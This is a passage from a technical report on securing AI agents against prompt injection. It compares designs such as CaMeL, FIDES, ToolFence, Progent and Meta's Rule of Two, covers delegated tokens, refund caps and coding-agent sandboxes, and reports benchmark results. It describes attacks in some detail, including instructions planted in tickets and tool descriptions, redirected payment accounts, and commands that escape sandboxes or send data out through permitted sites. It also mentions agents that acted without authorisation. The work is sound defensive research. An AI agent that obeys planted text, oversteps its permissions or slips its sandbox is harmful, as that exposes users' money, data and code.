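In 2023 Willison proposed dividing the work between two models. A planning model can use tools but never receives untrusted text, while a reading model processes that text but has no tools. Ordinary software passes data between them. If a task requires an address from an email, the reading model extracts it and the software stores it under a label. The planning model can then issue a command to send a report to the address under that label, and the software fills in the real address only when it runs the command. A planted sentence could make the reading model return the wrong address, but the sentence never reaches the planning model.

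Developers can limit the reader further by accepting only certain answers, such as yes or no. Suppose an agent has to find this month's invoices and email them to the accounts department. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest giving each file to a separate reader that answers only whether the file is an invoice. An attacker could still get a hostile file sent to accounts, but could have done the same by writing a real invoice. In *The Framing Gap*, separating the planner from the reader also stopped the disguised requests that had got past a specially trained model.

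### CaMeL

CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues published in March 2025, has the planning model write a complete program. Suppose a customer asks the kitchenware shop to refund the kettle in order 4471 and tell her what the courier wrote about it. The planner sees only her request and the descriptions of the tools, and might write this:

```
order = look_up_order(4471)
summary = reader("Summarise this note", order.delivery_note)
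issue_refund(4471, order.price)
send_reply(summary)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. At the second line, it gives the delivery note to the reading model. It also tags every value with its source and who may read it. A value made from other values inherits their tags, so the summary carries the tags of the delivery note.

Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against a policy. The shop's policy might require the order number to come from the customer's request and the amount to come from the payment system. Both requirements are met here, so the refund goes ahead. An instruction in the delivery note to refund a different order has no effect, because no line of the program refunds that order and the reader has no refund tool. The note's author could still make the summary false.

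*ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, manuscript dated November 2026) tested CaMeL on the AgentDojo benchmark using Alibaba's Qwen3-max. No attacks succeeded against CaMeL, compared with 21.2 per cent against an undefended agent. However, CaMeL completed only 43.1 per cent of ordinary tasks, compared with 66.3 per cent for the undefended agent, and took about 13 times as long on average (82 seconds instead of 6). CaMeL is a rival to the researchers' own system, but the loss of completed tasks is in line with other reports. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports a loss of up to 30 per cent on AgentDojo for this family of designs.

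Attacks on CaMeL still succeeded 12.3 per cent of the time when the researchers planted text in tool descriptions, which the planner reads because CaMeL's designers assume that tools are trustworthy. Somebody also has to write CaMeL's policies. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark of attacks adapted to particular defences, left CaMeL out of a second set of tasks after finding that it would need extensive policies for each group of tasks. A shop whose agent has three tools could write these policies more easily than a developer whose agent has dozens.

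### FIDES and its labels

Microsoft researchers built FIDES, which also tracks data but lets the model choose its next step as it goes. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give each piece of data a two-part information-flow label. One part says whether the data is trusted, and the other lists who may read it. When the agent combines data, the result is untrusted if any ingredient was, and only people who may read every ingredient may read the result:

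trusted ⊔ untrusted = untrusted

{Ana, staff} ⊔ {Ben, staff} = {staff}

The symbol ⊔ means "combined with". If an agent writes a note based on Ana's order and Ben's ticket, the shop's staff may read the note but neither customer may.

FIDES also labels the conversation. Once the model reads one untrusted sentence, the whole conversation becomes untrusted, because the software can't tell which sentences influenced the model's next choice. FIDES allows a call with real consequences only if the decision to make it and its inputs are trusted, and a call that sends data out only if every recipient is allowed to read that data. Developers can choose which rules apply to each tool, and can allow untrusted text in an email as long as its recipient is trusted.

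FIDES stores untrusted results under labels, as in the two-model design, to keep the conversation trusted for as long as possible. The planner can ask a reading model about those results or open them itself. If the planner opens a result, the conversation becomes untrusted and the software restricts later calls.

### The refund with labels

The shop might label its data like this:

| Data | Trusted? | Who may read it |
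|---|---|---|
| The customer's request to refund order 4471 | Yes | The customer and staff |
| Price and purchase date in the order record | Yes | The customer and staff |
| Delivery note in the order record | No | The customer and staff |
| Another customer's old ticket | No | That customer and staff |
| A refund amount copied from the price | Yes | The customer and staff |
| A refund amount copied from a ticket | No | Whoever may read the ticket |

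The rule for the refund tool is that the conversation, the order number and the amount must all be trusted. Three cases show its effect:

| What the agent tries to do | What is untrusted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Refund the price in the order record, without opening any tickets | Nothing | The refund goes ahead |
| Refund another order, after opening an old ticket that contains a planted instruction | The conversation and the order number | The software blocks it |
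| Refund the $15 that an employee promised this customer in an earlier ticket | The amount | The software blocks it, though the request is honest |

The promise of $15 is in a text field that customers can write to, so the software can't tell a real promise from an invented one. The shop could record promises in a field only staff can edit, and label that field trusted.

The shop could also ask the reading model for a yes or no on whether an employee promised a refund. Costa and colleagues let a policy accept a yes or no derived from untrusted text because it is too short to carry an instruction. But a planted ticket could still turn a no into a yes, so the shop should use this only where a wrong answer would do little harm.

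FIDES also assumes that the user is honest. A shop can't assume that about its customers, so its refund tool still has to check that the order belongs to the person asking and is within the return limit.

### What labels cost

In May 2025, Costa and colleagues reported tests of FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. Planted instructions succeeded 152 times against an ordinary agent and never against FIDES. When the researchers turned off the policy checks, 21 attacks succeeded because the planner could open untrusted text and then act on it. This table shows the share of ordinary tasks each agent completed when nobody was attacking:

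| Tasks | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent with label checks | FIDES with label checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack messages | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Some of the loss came from GPT-4o confusing the stored labels. With o1, a model that reasons before acting, FIDES completed 68 per cent of the travel tasks. Better models won't recover all of the banking tasks, because many require the agent to follow instructions in a file. Once the agent opens the file, the software treats the conversation as untrusted and blocks the payment, just as it blocked the promised $15.

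The result of zero depends on correct labels. The researchers marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, but a shop doesn't know in advance which fields attackers will use.

Kolluri and colleagues, from the same Microsoft group, argue that these comparisons are unfair to FIDES because the ordinary agent in them never has to ask permission. Many products ask a person to approve each action with real consequences. With OpenAI's o3-mini, an ordinary agent under that rule finished 24.3 per cent of AgentDojo tasks without help, compared with 50.1 per cent for FIDES. Labels therefore save work for a company that would otherwise require these approvals, but if a company would let the agent issue refunds unsupervised, adding labels means the agent completes fewer tasks.

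Their own system, Prudentia, raised the figure to 59.1 per cent by telling the planner about the labels and rules. It can also ask the user to vouch for a document instead of approving each action. If an email lists ten jobs, the user answers one question instead of ten, but if someone has planted an eleventh job and the user doesn't notice it, vouching for the email covers that job too.

### A permitted tool with an attacker's argument

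Checking which tools an agent may use doesn't stop untrusted text from changing the values the agent passes to them. In an example from *ToolFence*, a user asks an agent to pay $100 to the recipient named in a particular bill. A planted message from another source supplies a different account. The agent calls the right payment tool with the right amount, but the money goes to the attacker.

ToolFence turns the user's request into a set of narrow permissions before the agent reads anything. Each permission specifies a tool, the allowed source for each important value, the stage of the task when the tool may be used, and how many times it may be used. If the user asks the agent to pay a bill, for example, the recipient must come from the bill, and the agent may pay only once. Ordinary software checks each call against these permissions. If the agent needs a step that the permissions don't cover,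 a separate model decides whether the user's request justifies it.

On AgentDojo with Qwen3-max, no attacks succeeded and the agent completed 64.3 per cent of ordinary tasks, but tasks took 1.63 times as long as without a defence. On another benchmark, with a Llama model, removing the fixed checks on values raised the attack success rate from 5.1 to 24 per cent. Removing the separate model barely changed that rate, but it cut the share of tasks completed under attack from 44.3 to 35.8 per cent. The fixed checks therefore provide most of the security, and the separate model helps the agent complete its tasks under attack.

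That model is also a weak point. On AgentLAB, attackers spread their text over several records so that a harmful step looks like a necessary part of the job. These attacks succeeded 29.4 per cent of the time against ToolFence with Qwen3-max, compared with 76.3 per cent without a defence.

### Choosing where money and messages go

Lim, Chang and Lee (2026) point out in *SPILLWAY* that tools usually return names and addresses in fixed fields, such as an email's sender or a transaction's recipient, while most planted instructions are in free text. Their software lets an agent send something to an address if the user named that address or a read-only tool returned it in one of those fields. It normally refuses an address that appears only in the body of a message. This avoids writing a new plan or set of permissions for each task. A separate filter removes text that looks like an instruction,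 and a small model can reconsider some refusals.

In November 2026 they reported tests with three models on AgentDojo's four groups of tasks. AgentDojo's standard attack never redirected an action to an attacker's target in 2,847 attempts. Without attacks, the defended agents completed 52.2 per cent of tasks and the undefended agents completed 54.0 per cent. A stronger attacker, a model trained to write injections, succeeded 0.6 per cent of the time in a test that replayed its prepared attacks without letting it revise them.

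The check covers where data goes but not what it contains. In Zenity's attack on the replica of McKinsey's agent, the agent sent the customer file to the address that had emailed the agent. That address would have been in the sender field, so this kind of check would probably have allowed the reply. This is a serious gap for support agents because their job is to answer strangers.

### Planted data that contains no instruction

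An attacker can succeed by planting false information, without changing which tools the agent calls. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) distinguishes data that supplies details for a task the user authorised from data that adds a new task. If a user asks an agent to find the quarterly report and send it to Alice, the search result has to supply the file's name but should not be able to add another recipient. The paper's system, SARA, kept the attack success rate at or below 0.63 per cent in its four main tests on AgentDojo and AgentDyn.

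An invented return limit in an old ticket supplies a detail for an authorised task, so this distinction would not catch it. FIDES could stop a refund based on the ticket, but in its usual set-up it doesn't check replies to the user. To keep the false limit out of replies, the shop would have to require trusted sources for policy statements as well as payments.

Lim and colleagues describe other work on attacks that imitate metadata inside untrusted text, for instance by making part of a message look like a record of who sent it. These attacks got past most of the defences researchers tried, but not CaMeL under its strict policy. That policy also prevents some useful work, because it keeps untrusted values out of sensitive calls even when they are accurate.

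An honest user can unknowingly pass false information to the agent. In a test of ToolFence's permissions, the full set of checks allowed five harmful calls, all from one task in which the user's request gave the attacker's account as a new landlord's. Because the account number came from the user, a check on its origin could not catch the fraud.

### Tasks whose plan depends on what the agent reads

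AgentDojo, the benchmark used in most of these tests, favours designs that plan ahead. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) found in *AgentDyn* that only 6 of its 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan along the way. They wrote 60 tasks that all require such changes, covering shopping, GitHub and daily life. Each task also includes an honest instruction from a third party, such as a checkout page that tells the user to log in first.

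They tested 12 models and 10 defences. These are the results for GPT-4o with four defences that limit what the agent can do:

| Defence | How it limits the agent | Ordinary tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 53.3% | 37.8% |
| CaMeL | Fixes the program in advance | 0% | 0% |
| Tool Filter | Removes tools that seem unnecessary at the start | 8.3% | 4.2% |
| Progent | Updates the rules for each tool during the task | 6.7% | 1.7% |
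| DRIFT | Starts with a plan and checks departures from it | 30.0% | 0.8% |

CaMeL completed no tasks with any of the four main models. Its planner isn't shown web pages, so it can't plan a step that is described only on one. Every task in AgentDyn requires such a step, so the result doesn't show how often a real company would need one. The attacks used an old, fixed text that the researchers call relatively weak against the latest models. Three of the researchers had helped to develop DRIFT, the best performer in this table, though they also criticise it for losing so many tasks.

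Systems that check each action instead of fixing the whole plan do better. SPILLWAY completed an average of 44.8 per cent of AgentDyn's tasks under attack with GPT-4o mini, without sending anything to an attacker's target. *AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) repeats a step with the suspicious text cleaned and checks whether the agent still proposes the same action. In its AgentDojo tests, no attack succeeded and agents completed 76.1 per cent of tasks under attack. But AgentSentry relies on the model's behaviour in the repeated steps, so its success in tests is not a guarantee, whereas the design of CaMeL's program rules out unplanned calls.

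### Why a bug fix is harder than a refund

A refund takes nearly the same steps whatever the ticket says, so a shop can decide in advance which tools its customer-service agent will use and where each value must come from. But a developer who asks a coding agent to fix an invoice bug can't name the file to change, because the agent has to read the bug report and the code to find it. The manual for a date library may then show that the project needs a different function, and a failed test may lead the agent to another file.

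*AutoDojo* classes seven of AgentDyn's 20 GitHub tasks as fully specified by the user. Another eight leave a detail for the agent to find, and five leave the action itself open. In a test on a copy of GitLab, a site for sharing code, Prudentia stopped every attack without asking for any approvals. But the users in that test only wanted to post a comment or vote for a post, which an agent can do without reading what strangers have written.

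A fixed plan gives a coding agent weaker protection than it gave in the calendar example, where the attacker could only alter an email that a person would read. The plan for the invoice bug might be to read the manual, edit a file and run the tests. A planted passage in the manual can't add a step, but it can change the code the agent writes in the file. The next step runs that code, which can do whatever the developer's account allows.

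The software could use labels to block this, marking the edited file as untrusted and refusing to run it. That would also block the legitimate fix, since the agent learned how to write it from the same manual. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues examine ten applications, including a software-engineering agent, for which only the two-model design is suitable. The model that reads the manual could, for instance, return just a function's name and the types of its inputs. This would be enough for some calls to a library, but the agent would lose the explanations and warnings that often make up most of a manual.

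### Versions in products

GitHub's Agentic Workflows and OpenAI's issue-sorting workflow already separate reading an issue from acting on it. For interactive coding, Kolluri and colleagues report that GitHub Copilot Chat in Visual Studio Code runs read-only tools automatically and asks the user to approve the rest instead of using a label to decide.

Microsoft has published the code for FIDES with a tutorial, so other companies can add labels to their own agents. Labels would help with the weakness GitLost exposed, in which GitHub's separate job posted a private file in a public comment. If the file had carried a list of permitted readers, the software could have blocked the comment because the public was not on the list.

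## How much can permissions limit the damage from a hijacked agent?

A hijacked agent can do only what its tools and credentials allow. If the kitchenware shop's payment system blocks any refund above $100, a planted ticket can't extract $5,000 in one payment, however it's worded and whichever model the shop uses. Permissions can strictly limit some losses. They help less when the agent's job needs wide access, as a coding agent's often does, and they don't stop an attacker from misusing whatever access remains.

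### Whose authority the agent uses

When the shop's agent asks for an order, the order system has to decide whether to release it. The answer depends on whose account the agent is using:

| Account | What the order system checks | Orders a planted ticket could expose |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own service account (an account for a program) | The agent may read orders | All of them |
| The employee who runs the agent | The employee may read this order | All that the employee can open |
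| The customer the agent is serving | The order belongs to this customer | That customer's own |

A service account shared across all customers is the easiest to set up, and it creates the confused deputy problem that Hardy described. The stranger who planted the ticket has no right to see Ana's order, but the order system checks only the agent's permissions, and the agent is allowed to read every order. The agent's service key made the Supabase attack possible in the same way.

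*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by Australia's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) and agencies from the US, UK, Canada and New Zealand, describes a hypothetical company that lets a purchasing agent use its financial systems, email and contracts. The company reviews those permissions only at the start. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent relies on, then uses the agent's access to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent made every change.

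Running the agent under an employee's account limits it to what that employee can access, which is often a great deal. In Manifold's attack on Azure DevOps, the agent leaked data from other projects because it had the reviewer's permissions. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) advises security teams to check whom an agent is acting for, since a valid credential doesn't show which actions anyone has authorised.

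### Delegated identity and short-lived tokens

With delegated identity, the agent has its own identity and carries proof of whom it is working for. Suppose Ana signs in to the shop and asks about her kettle. The login system issues a token that names Ana as the customer and the support agent as the program acting for her. The token covers Ana's orders and one refund request, and it expires after ten minutes. The order tool reads the customer's name from the token and ignores any name the model supplies, so a planted instruction to look up another customer's orders fails.

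Auth0, which sells identity software, likewise advises against letting an agent borrow a user's session. The agent then usually has all the user's rights, and the logs may not show whether the user or the agent took an action.

Most of the parts for this already exist. OAuth 2.0 is a widely used standard for issuing such tokens, and MCP already relies on it, according to *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* by Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) at NIST, the US standards institute. But the paper still lists delegation "on behalf of" a user among its open questions.

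A short lifetime limits what a thief can do with a stolen token. Someone used Cline's publishing token about two weeks after the attacker had probably taken it. A token that expired with the release job would have stopped working by then, though the attacker could still have published while the job ran. Expiry doesn't stop a hijack in progress, because the agent is using a valid token.

A proxy, a program that sits between the agent and the service, can add the token to each request so that the agent never needs to have it. Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) suggests this. A planted instruction can't make the model reveal a token that was never in its context window, but it can still make the agent send requests through the proxy.

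The service also has to check permission at every call. In another invented case from ASD's ACSC, a support agent checks its permissions once at start-up and keeps relying on that result. An attacker who compromises its scheduling tool can then use account-management functions that should have required a fresh check, and go on to reach the agents that handle billing and refunds.

### Filtering retrieval by the requester's rights

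The same principle applies to the knowledge base, where the search software can discard every passage that the person asking isn't allowed to open before ranking the rest. In the earlier example of a customer asking about a cracked kettle after 40 days, this filter would remove the planted ticket on breakages, because it belongs to another customer's account. The article on the 30-day return limit would then be back in the top three.

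The filter would also remove the genuine ticket about a chipped pan, because that ticket belongs to another customer too. The shop could keep such knowledge by having staff turn solved tickets into articles. Staff would need to check each claim they copy, because articles are open to everyone and the filter would let through any falsehood in them.

This filter protects private records better than it keeps out planted text. It would not have stopped EchoLeak, and an employee's agent that searches all tickets would still find the planted one. Booth and colleagues also raise the problem of judging how sensitive an answer is when it combines several sources that the requester is allowed to open separately.

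A stricter rule also considers who wrote the text. David C recommends an idea from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista, in which a model that processes someone's text drops to that person's privileges. With ∩ meaning "only what both sides have in common", the combined rule is:

allowed actions = agent's rights ∩ requester's rights ∩ rights of everyone whose text the agent has read

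A system can limit an agent to actions that everyone whose text it has read is allowed to take. For example, if Ana's agent opens a ticket written by Ben, who has no right to refund Ana's order, the agent can no longer refund it. Information-flow labels are one way to enforce this rule. The rule would stop a planted ticket from triggering a payment, but it would also block many legitimate tasks that involve reading a stranger's text.

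### Limits for the shop and the invoice project

Both running examples can use narrower controls that don't require tracking every author:

| Agent | Control | What a hijacked agent can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Support | The lookup tool opens only the signed-in customer's orders | Mishandle that customer's orders |
| Support | The agent that reads tickets can only request refunds, and a separate program pays them | Request a refund on an order that passes the program's checks |
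| Support | The payment system caps the amount and number of refunds | Take money up to the cap |
| Coding | Each token opens one repository | Leak or damage that repository |
| Coding | The token can propose changes but not merge them | Propose harmful code that a reviewer misses |
| Coding | Publishing keys stay in a separate release job | Plant code that the release job later publishes |

Separating read tools from write tools lets the shop give each part of the job its own credential. The agent that searches tickets and orders gets a read-only credential. The refund program accepts only an order number and an amount, then checks the owner, purchase date and price against the payment records. ASD's ACSC recommends defining such roles explicitly, with names like "Reader" and "Actuator", and forbidding agents from changing their own privileges.

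A token limited to one repository would have prevented the GitLost leak. Cline kept its publishing keys out of the job that read issues, but this was not enough because that job shared a cache with the release job. A narrow token also does little on a developer's own machine if the agent can read the developer's saved passwords.

### Five hijacks in a thousand tickets

Suppose an attacker sends the shop 1,000 hostile tickets and each has a 0.5 per cent chance of hijacking the agent. The shop should expect five hijacks. If a hijacked agent can refund $5,000 per ticket, the expected loss is $25,000. A cap of $100 per ticket reduces the expected loss to $500.

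With n tickets, a success rate of p and a limit of L dollars per ticket, the two figures to compare are:

expected loss = n × p × L

greatest possible loss = n × L

The model affects only p, which the shop can estimate but not guarantee. The payment system sets L. If the attacker finds better wording, or the shop switches to a weaker model, the results change like this:

| Success rate | Hijacks | Loss at $5,000 each | Loss at $100 each |
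|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5 | $25,000 | $500 |
| 5% | 50 | $250,000 | $5,000 |
| 100% | 1,000 | $5,000,000 | $100,000 |

To match the cap's effect by improving the model alone, the shop would have to cut the attack success rate from 0.5 to 0.01 per cent, and the rate would stay that low only if no attacker found a more effective text.

The refund cap has to apply to the whole ticket or order, not just to each payment. Otherwise a hijacked agent could issue 50 refunds of $100 on one ticket, and the attacker would still get $5,000. The attacker also chooses how many tickets to send, so the shop needs a limit on total refunds. If the payment system stops automatic refunds at $1,000 a day, the shop can lose at most $1,000 a day, however many tickets arrive.

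These limits also delay legitimate refunds. Any refund above $100 has to wait for an employee, and an attacker who uses up the daily total makes every other customer wait too. If the shop makes 2,000 refunds a month and 3 per cent exceed $100, staff have to handle 60. That is little extra work for a kitchenware shop, but it would be a lot for a furniture shop, where most refunds would exceed the cap.

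A dollar cap can't limit the exposure of private data, but the shop can limit how many records one hijack exposes. Zenity Labs estimated about 100 rows per attempt for the replica of McKinsey's agent. At that rate, five hijacks would expose about 500 customers. If the lookup tool opened only the signed-in customer's orders, five hijacks would expose at most five customers, and none if the attacker was the one signed in.

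### Progent

The shop can write its refund rules by hand because its agent has three tools. An assistant with dozens of tools needs different permissions for every request. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, have a language model write the rules for each task and ordinary software enforce them on every tool call. For Ana's refund, the rules might be:

```
forbid issue_refund when not (amount <= 100)
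allow issue_refund when order == 4471
```

The first is a standing rule that the shop sets and the model can't override. The second is specific to Ana's request. Progent applies "forbid" rules first and blocks any call that no rule allows. When it blocks a call, it sends the agent the reason so that the agent can continue with the rest of the task.

The rules can change as the agent gathers information. In one example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. At first the agent may only search for that email. One task on the list is to summarize recent messages and post the summary on Slack, so the model proposes rules that allow reading mail and posting to Slack. Once the agent has looked up the recipient's Slack name, the model narrows the posting rule to that recipient. One of the recent messages contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger,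 but Progent blocks the call because no rule allows the agent to send email.

A program called an SMT solver, which checks logical formulas, compares each new set of rules with the old one. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, the new policy P′ takes effect automatically only when:

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

If the new rules, P′, would allow anything that the old rules, P, blocked, the change needs approval. A planted instruction therefore can't widen the agent's permissions unnoticed, even if it fools the model that writes the rules.

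Shi and colleagues tested Progent with GPT-4o on AgentDojo and on another benchmark, ASB:

| Test | Attack success rate without Progent | With Progent |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 39.9% | 1.0% |
| ASB | 70.3% | 3.9% |

In these tests the software approved every request for wider permissions, to imitate a careless user. The 1.0 per cent therefore reflects how well the model wrote the rules. It does not test the guarantee, which depends on somebody refusing bad requests. Most of the reduction in successful attacks came from the first set of rules, written before the agent had read anything. With those rules alone, attacks on AgentDojo succeeded 2.5 per cent of the time.

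Only 6 per cent of rule changes on AgentDojo widened the permissions, so a person would have had few to approve. No attacks succeeded when a person reviewed the rules, but the researchers assumed a vigilant reviewer who would reject a malicious address. Most of the remaining failures on ASB involved attack tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools.

Progent preserved the agent's usefulness on both benchmarks, but agents using it completed very few tasks on AgentDyn, where every task requires a change of plan.

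Progent also can't stop an attack that uses only the permissions the task needs. Shi and colleagues removed two attacks from AgentDojo for this reason, which both steered the agent towards a different but real hotel. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) adds that Progent doesn't stop attacks on the agent's written answers, and that its guarantees depend on correct and complete rules, which are easy to get wrong when written by hand.

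For a coding agent, the rule for running commands is the hardest to write. If the rule checks a command's text, whoever writes it has to anticipate every option that could start another program, as Meged's attack on Anthropic's workflow showed. A refund rule is easier to write because it only has to compare two numbers.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published on 31 October 2025, gives developers a simpler test. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

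- A: it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change something or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three properties within a single context window should not act on its own. It needs at least a person's approval or "another reliable means of validation". The rule builds on Willison's lethal trifecta but expands the third property to include making changes, so it also covers false refunds and deleted files.

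The shop's agent has all three properties: it reads strangers' tickets (A), opens private orders (B), and sends replies and refunds (C). The shop can't give up A, because customers have to be able to write in. Without B, the agent could answer only general questions, so the remaining choice is to restrict the replies and refunds it can send.

Meta does this with a public travel assistant, which asks a person to confirm each booking or payment. That works because users are spending their own money and have a reason to check. A customer asked to confirm her own refund would always say yes, so the shop needs an employee or the payment system to check it. A program that compares the order's owner, date and amount with the shop's records could reasonably count as reliable validation.

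For coding, Meta describes an internal agent that has B and C. Because the agent can change production systems, the company filters everything it reads by author and has people review sources that the filter wrongly rejects. A stranger's report about the invoice bug would not pass this filter. The developer could rewrite the report in their own words, but might copy the attacker's sentence into it. If the project is public, the agent could instead work with A and C on a copy of the code that contains no passwords or private files, and propose a change.

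An agent's permissions can also change mid-session. For example, it can browse the web first, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal files. Dongol's analysis supports this order only if the context window holds nothing private when browsing starts. Any planted text the agent read while browsing stays in the window after the change and can still distort its answer.

### Do useful agents need all three?

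Critics object that the most valuable agents combine all three properties. Evoke Security (2025), a security vendor, complains that the permitted combinations either limit what an agent can do or shift the burden to the user, "which we know fails". The person who proposed dropping to the author's privileges acknowledged that this, too, would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents", according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site.

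Meta acknowledges that some uses people want don't fit, such as an agent working in the background, where asking for approval would be disruptive or ineffective. It says that conventional software checks and human approval are the best options for now, and that it is researching agents that supervise other agents. A supervising agent is a weaker safeguard than a cap because an attacker may be able to fool it too.

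Many useful agents do need some of each property, as the critics say, but they rarely need an unlimited amount. The rule counts both a $100 refund on the customer's own order and a transfer of any size to any account as property C. The refund is useful, and its worst outcome is affordable. Counting properties quickly identifies agents that need attention, but the loss calculation is a better way to decide how much access to give them.

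Permissions limit the damage less effectively for coding agents. Nobody can put a dollar limit on a code change, and one altered line may reach every user of a program. A developer can restrict which repository the agent changes and who releases the result, but an agent with enough freedom to do its job can still write harmful code.

### What official and industry guidance asks for

Government agencies now largely agree on these controls. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend that each agent have its own identity, the minimum access for its task, credentials that expire when the job ends, and rate limits. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the NCSC gave similar advice on 20 August 2026, after several incidents in which AI systems acted without authorisation. The NCSC calls its advice interim and plans to replace it with formal guidance.

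The joint guidance tells organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which is stricter than most companies would like. This would seem to rule out a support agent that reads customers' addresses, even with a cap on refunds, and a coding agent with access to private code.

OWASP (2025), a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, released a list for agents in December 2025. Its first three entries are goal hijacking, tool misuse, and the abuse of identity and privilege. The list also introduces "least agency", which Auth0 explains as limiting both what an agent can access and how freely it may act without checking back. The shop applies least privilege when it restricts the refund tool to one order, and least agency when it requires an employee to approve any refund above $100.

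NIST has not yet set rules. In a February concept paper, Booth and colleagues ask how to establish least privilege for an agent whose actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed", which is the difficulty with the invoice bug. The proposed project would focus on agents inside companies. It leaves out retrieval-augmented generation and might cover public-facing agents only later, so the first results may not help the shop much. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports more than 600 formal responses to the concept paper.

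There is little good evidence on how many deployed agents meet these standards. Kiteworks' *CISA Drew the Red Lines on Agentic AI* claims in its headline that most already exceed the limits set in the joint guidance, but Kiteworks sells security products and benefits from that conclusion. The Supabase, GitLost and Cline cases all involved credentials broader than the job required. They came to light because something went wrong or a researcher went looking, so they can't show how common this mistake is among companies. A useful survey would compare the permissions each agent holds with the ones it uses, which a company can work out from its access logs.

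## What does a sandbox contain, and what gets out?

A payment system can check every refund against a cap, but nobody can write a rule for every command a coding agent might run, so a sandbox lets the agent run almost anything and limits which files and networks each command can reach. These limits hold even when the model acts on planted text. But data can still leave through permitted sites, and some of an agent's helper programs run outside the sandbox.

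### File limits and network limits

Suppose the invoice bug report contains a planted instruction, and the coding agent runs the command it asks for. The command tries to read the developer's saved keys, add a line to the file that runs whenever the developer opens a terminal, and send the keys to the attacker. With the limits that Claude Code applies when its sandbox is on, the results would be:

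| | No sandbox | File limits only | File and network limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Anything the developer's account can open | Almost the same, including the keys | Almost the same, including the keys |
| Change | Anything the account can change | The project and a temporary folder | The project and a temporary folder |
| Send | Anything it has read, to anyone | Anything it has read, to anyone | Data to permitted sites only |

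File limits alone wouldn't protect the keys, because the command could still read them and send them out. Network limits alone would stop the command from sending the keys but not from changing the start-up file. The next time the developer opened a terminal, the added line would run outside the sandbox and could send the keys. Anthropic therefore tells developers that a sandbox needs both file and network limits.

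Codex's limits on file changes and on network access have each failed separately. According to OSV's *CVE-2025-59532* (2025), an entry in a public database of software flaws, versions up to 0.38.0 could allow changes in a folder chosen by the model, even if it was outside the project. The block on network access still worked. In versions 0.137.0 and 0.138.0, the security company Aikido found that some commands could reach the network without going through the configured proxy.

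### What enforces the limits

Agents on a developer's machine usually rely on the operating system to enforce the sandbox. Claude Code, Codex and Cursor all use Seatbelt on macOS, and Claude Code and Codex use bubblewrap on Linux. The operating system applies the limits to a command and every program it starts, so an attacker can't avoid them by hiding a harmful step inside a script. A rule that checks a command's text before it runs does not provide this protection, as Meged showed with Anthropic's workflow.

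To limit network access, Claude Code on Linux runs a sandboxed command in an environment with no network connection of its own. Traffic can leave only through a proxy outside the sandbox, which checks each requested site against an allow-list. Programs that can't use a proxy, including most database drivers, can't connect.

A developer can also put the whole agent in a container or a virtual machine. A container gives programs their own view of files and networks but shares the core of the host's operating system. A virtual machine runs a separate operating system, which is harder to break out of but takes more memory. Both can enclose the agent's own tools and helpers, while Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers only shell commands. Anything the developer copies into either one is still exposed.

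### The defaults in four products

Vendors have chosen quite different starting points. This comparison draws on Anthropic's documentation, OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, GitHub's firewall guide and Cursor's *Run Modes*:

| Agent | On by default? | Where commands can write | Where they can connect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | No | Once on, the project and a temporary folder | Once on, nowhere until someone approves a site |
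| Codex on the developer's machine | Yes | The project and temporary folders | Nowhere |
| GitHub's Copilot cloud agent | Yes | The GitHub machine running the job | GitHub's own hosts and a list of package sites |
| Cursor | Yes, in its recommended mode | The project and temporary folders | Nearly 100 listed domains and groups of domains |

*Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that SpaceX, which bought Cursor in August, renamed it Grok Build at the end of November 2026.

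Codex's default of no network access protects best against theft, but it also prevents the agent from installing software it needs, such as a date library for a bug fix. OpenAI's cloud version of Codex installs software first, with the network on, then normally disconnects and removes stored secrets before the agent starts. A malicious package could still steal those secrets during installation.

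By default, Claude Code and Cursor let commands read files outside the project. Both now offer a stricter setting, which Cursor added in October 2026. The default is convenient because many programs need libraries and settings stored elsewhere, but it leaves network limits as the main protection for the developer's keys.

Both products also let the agent rerun a command outside the sandbox if the sandbox made it fail. Depending on the settings, the user or a second model reviews the rerun. An attacker could include a plausible reason for the rerun in the planted text. In Claude Code, a standing rule that permits a command also approves its rerun, so the user may not be asked. If a program the sandbox requires is missing, Claude Code runs commands without a sandbox by default. Anthropic provides settings to turn off both the reruns and this default, and a company that depends on the sandbox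 should use them.

### Permitted sites that accept uploads

An egress allow-list controls which sites a command can contact, but not what the command does there. The coding agent may need github.com to fetch a library, but an attacker with an account there can use it to receive data. Anthropic warns that allowing a domain as broad as github.com can make data theft possible.

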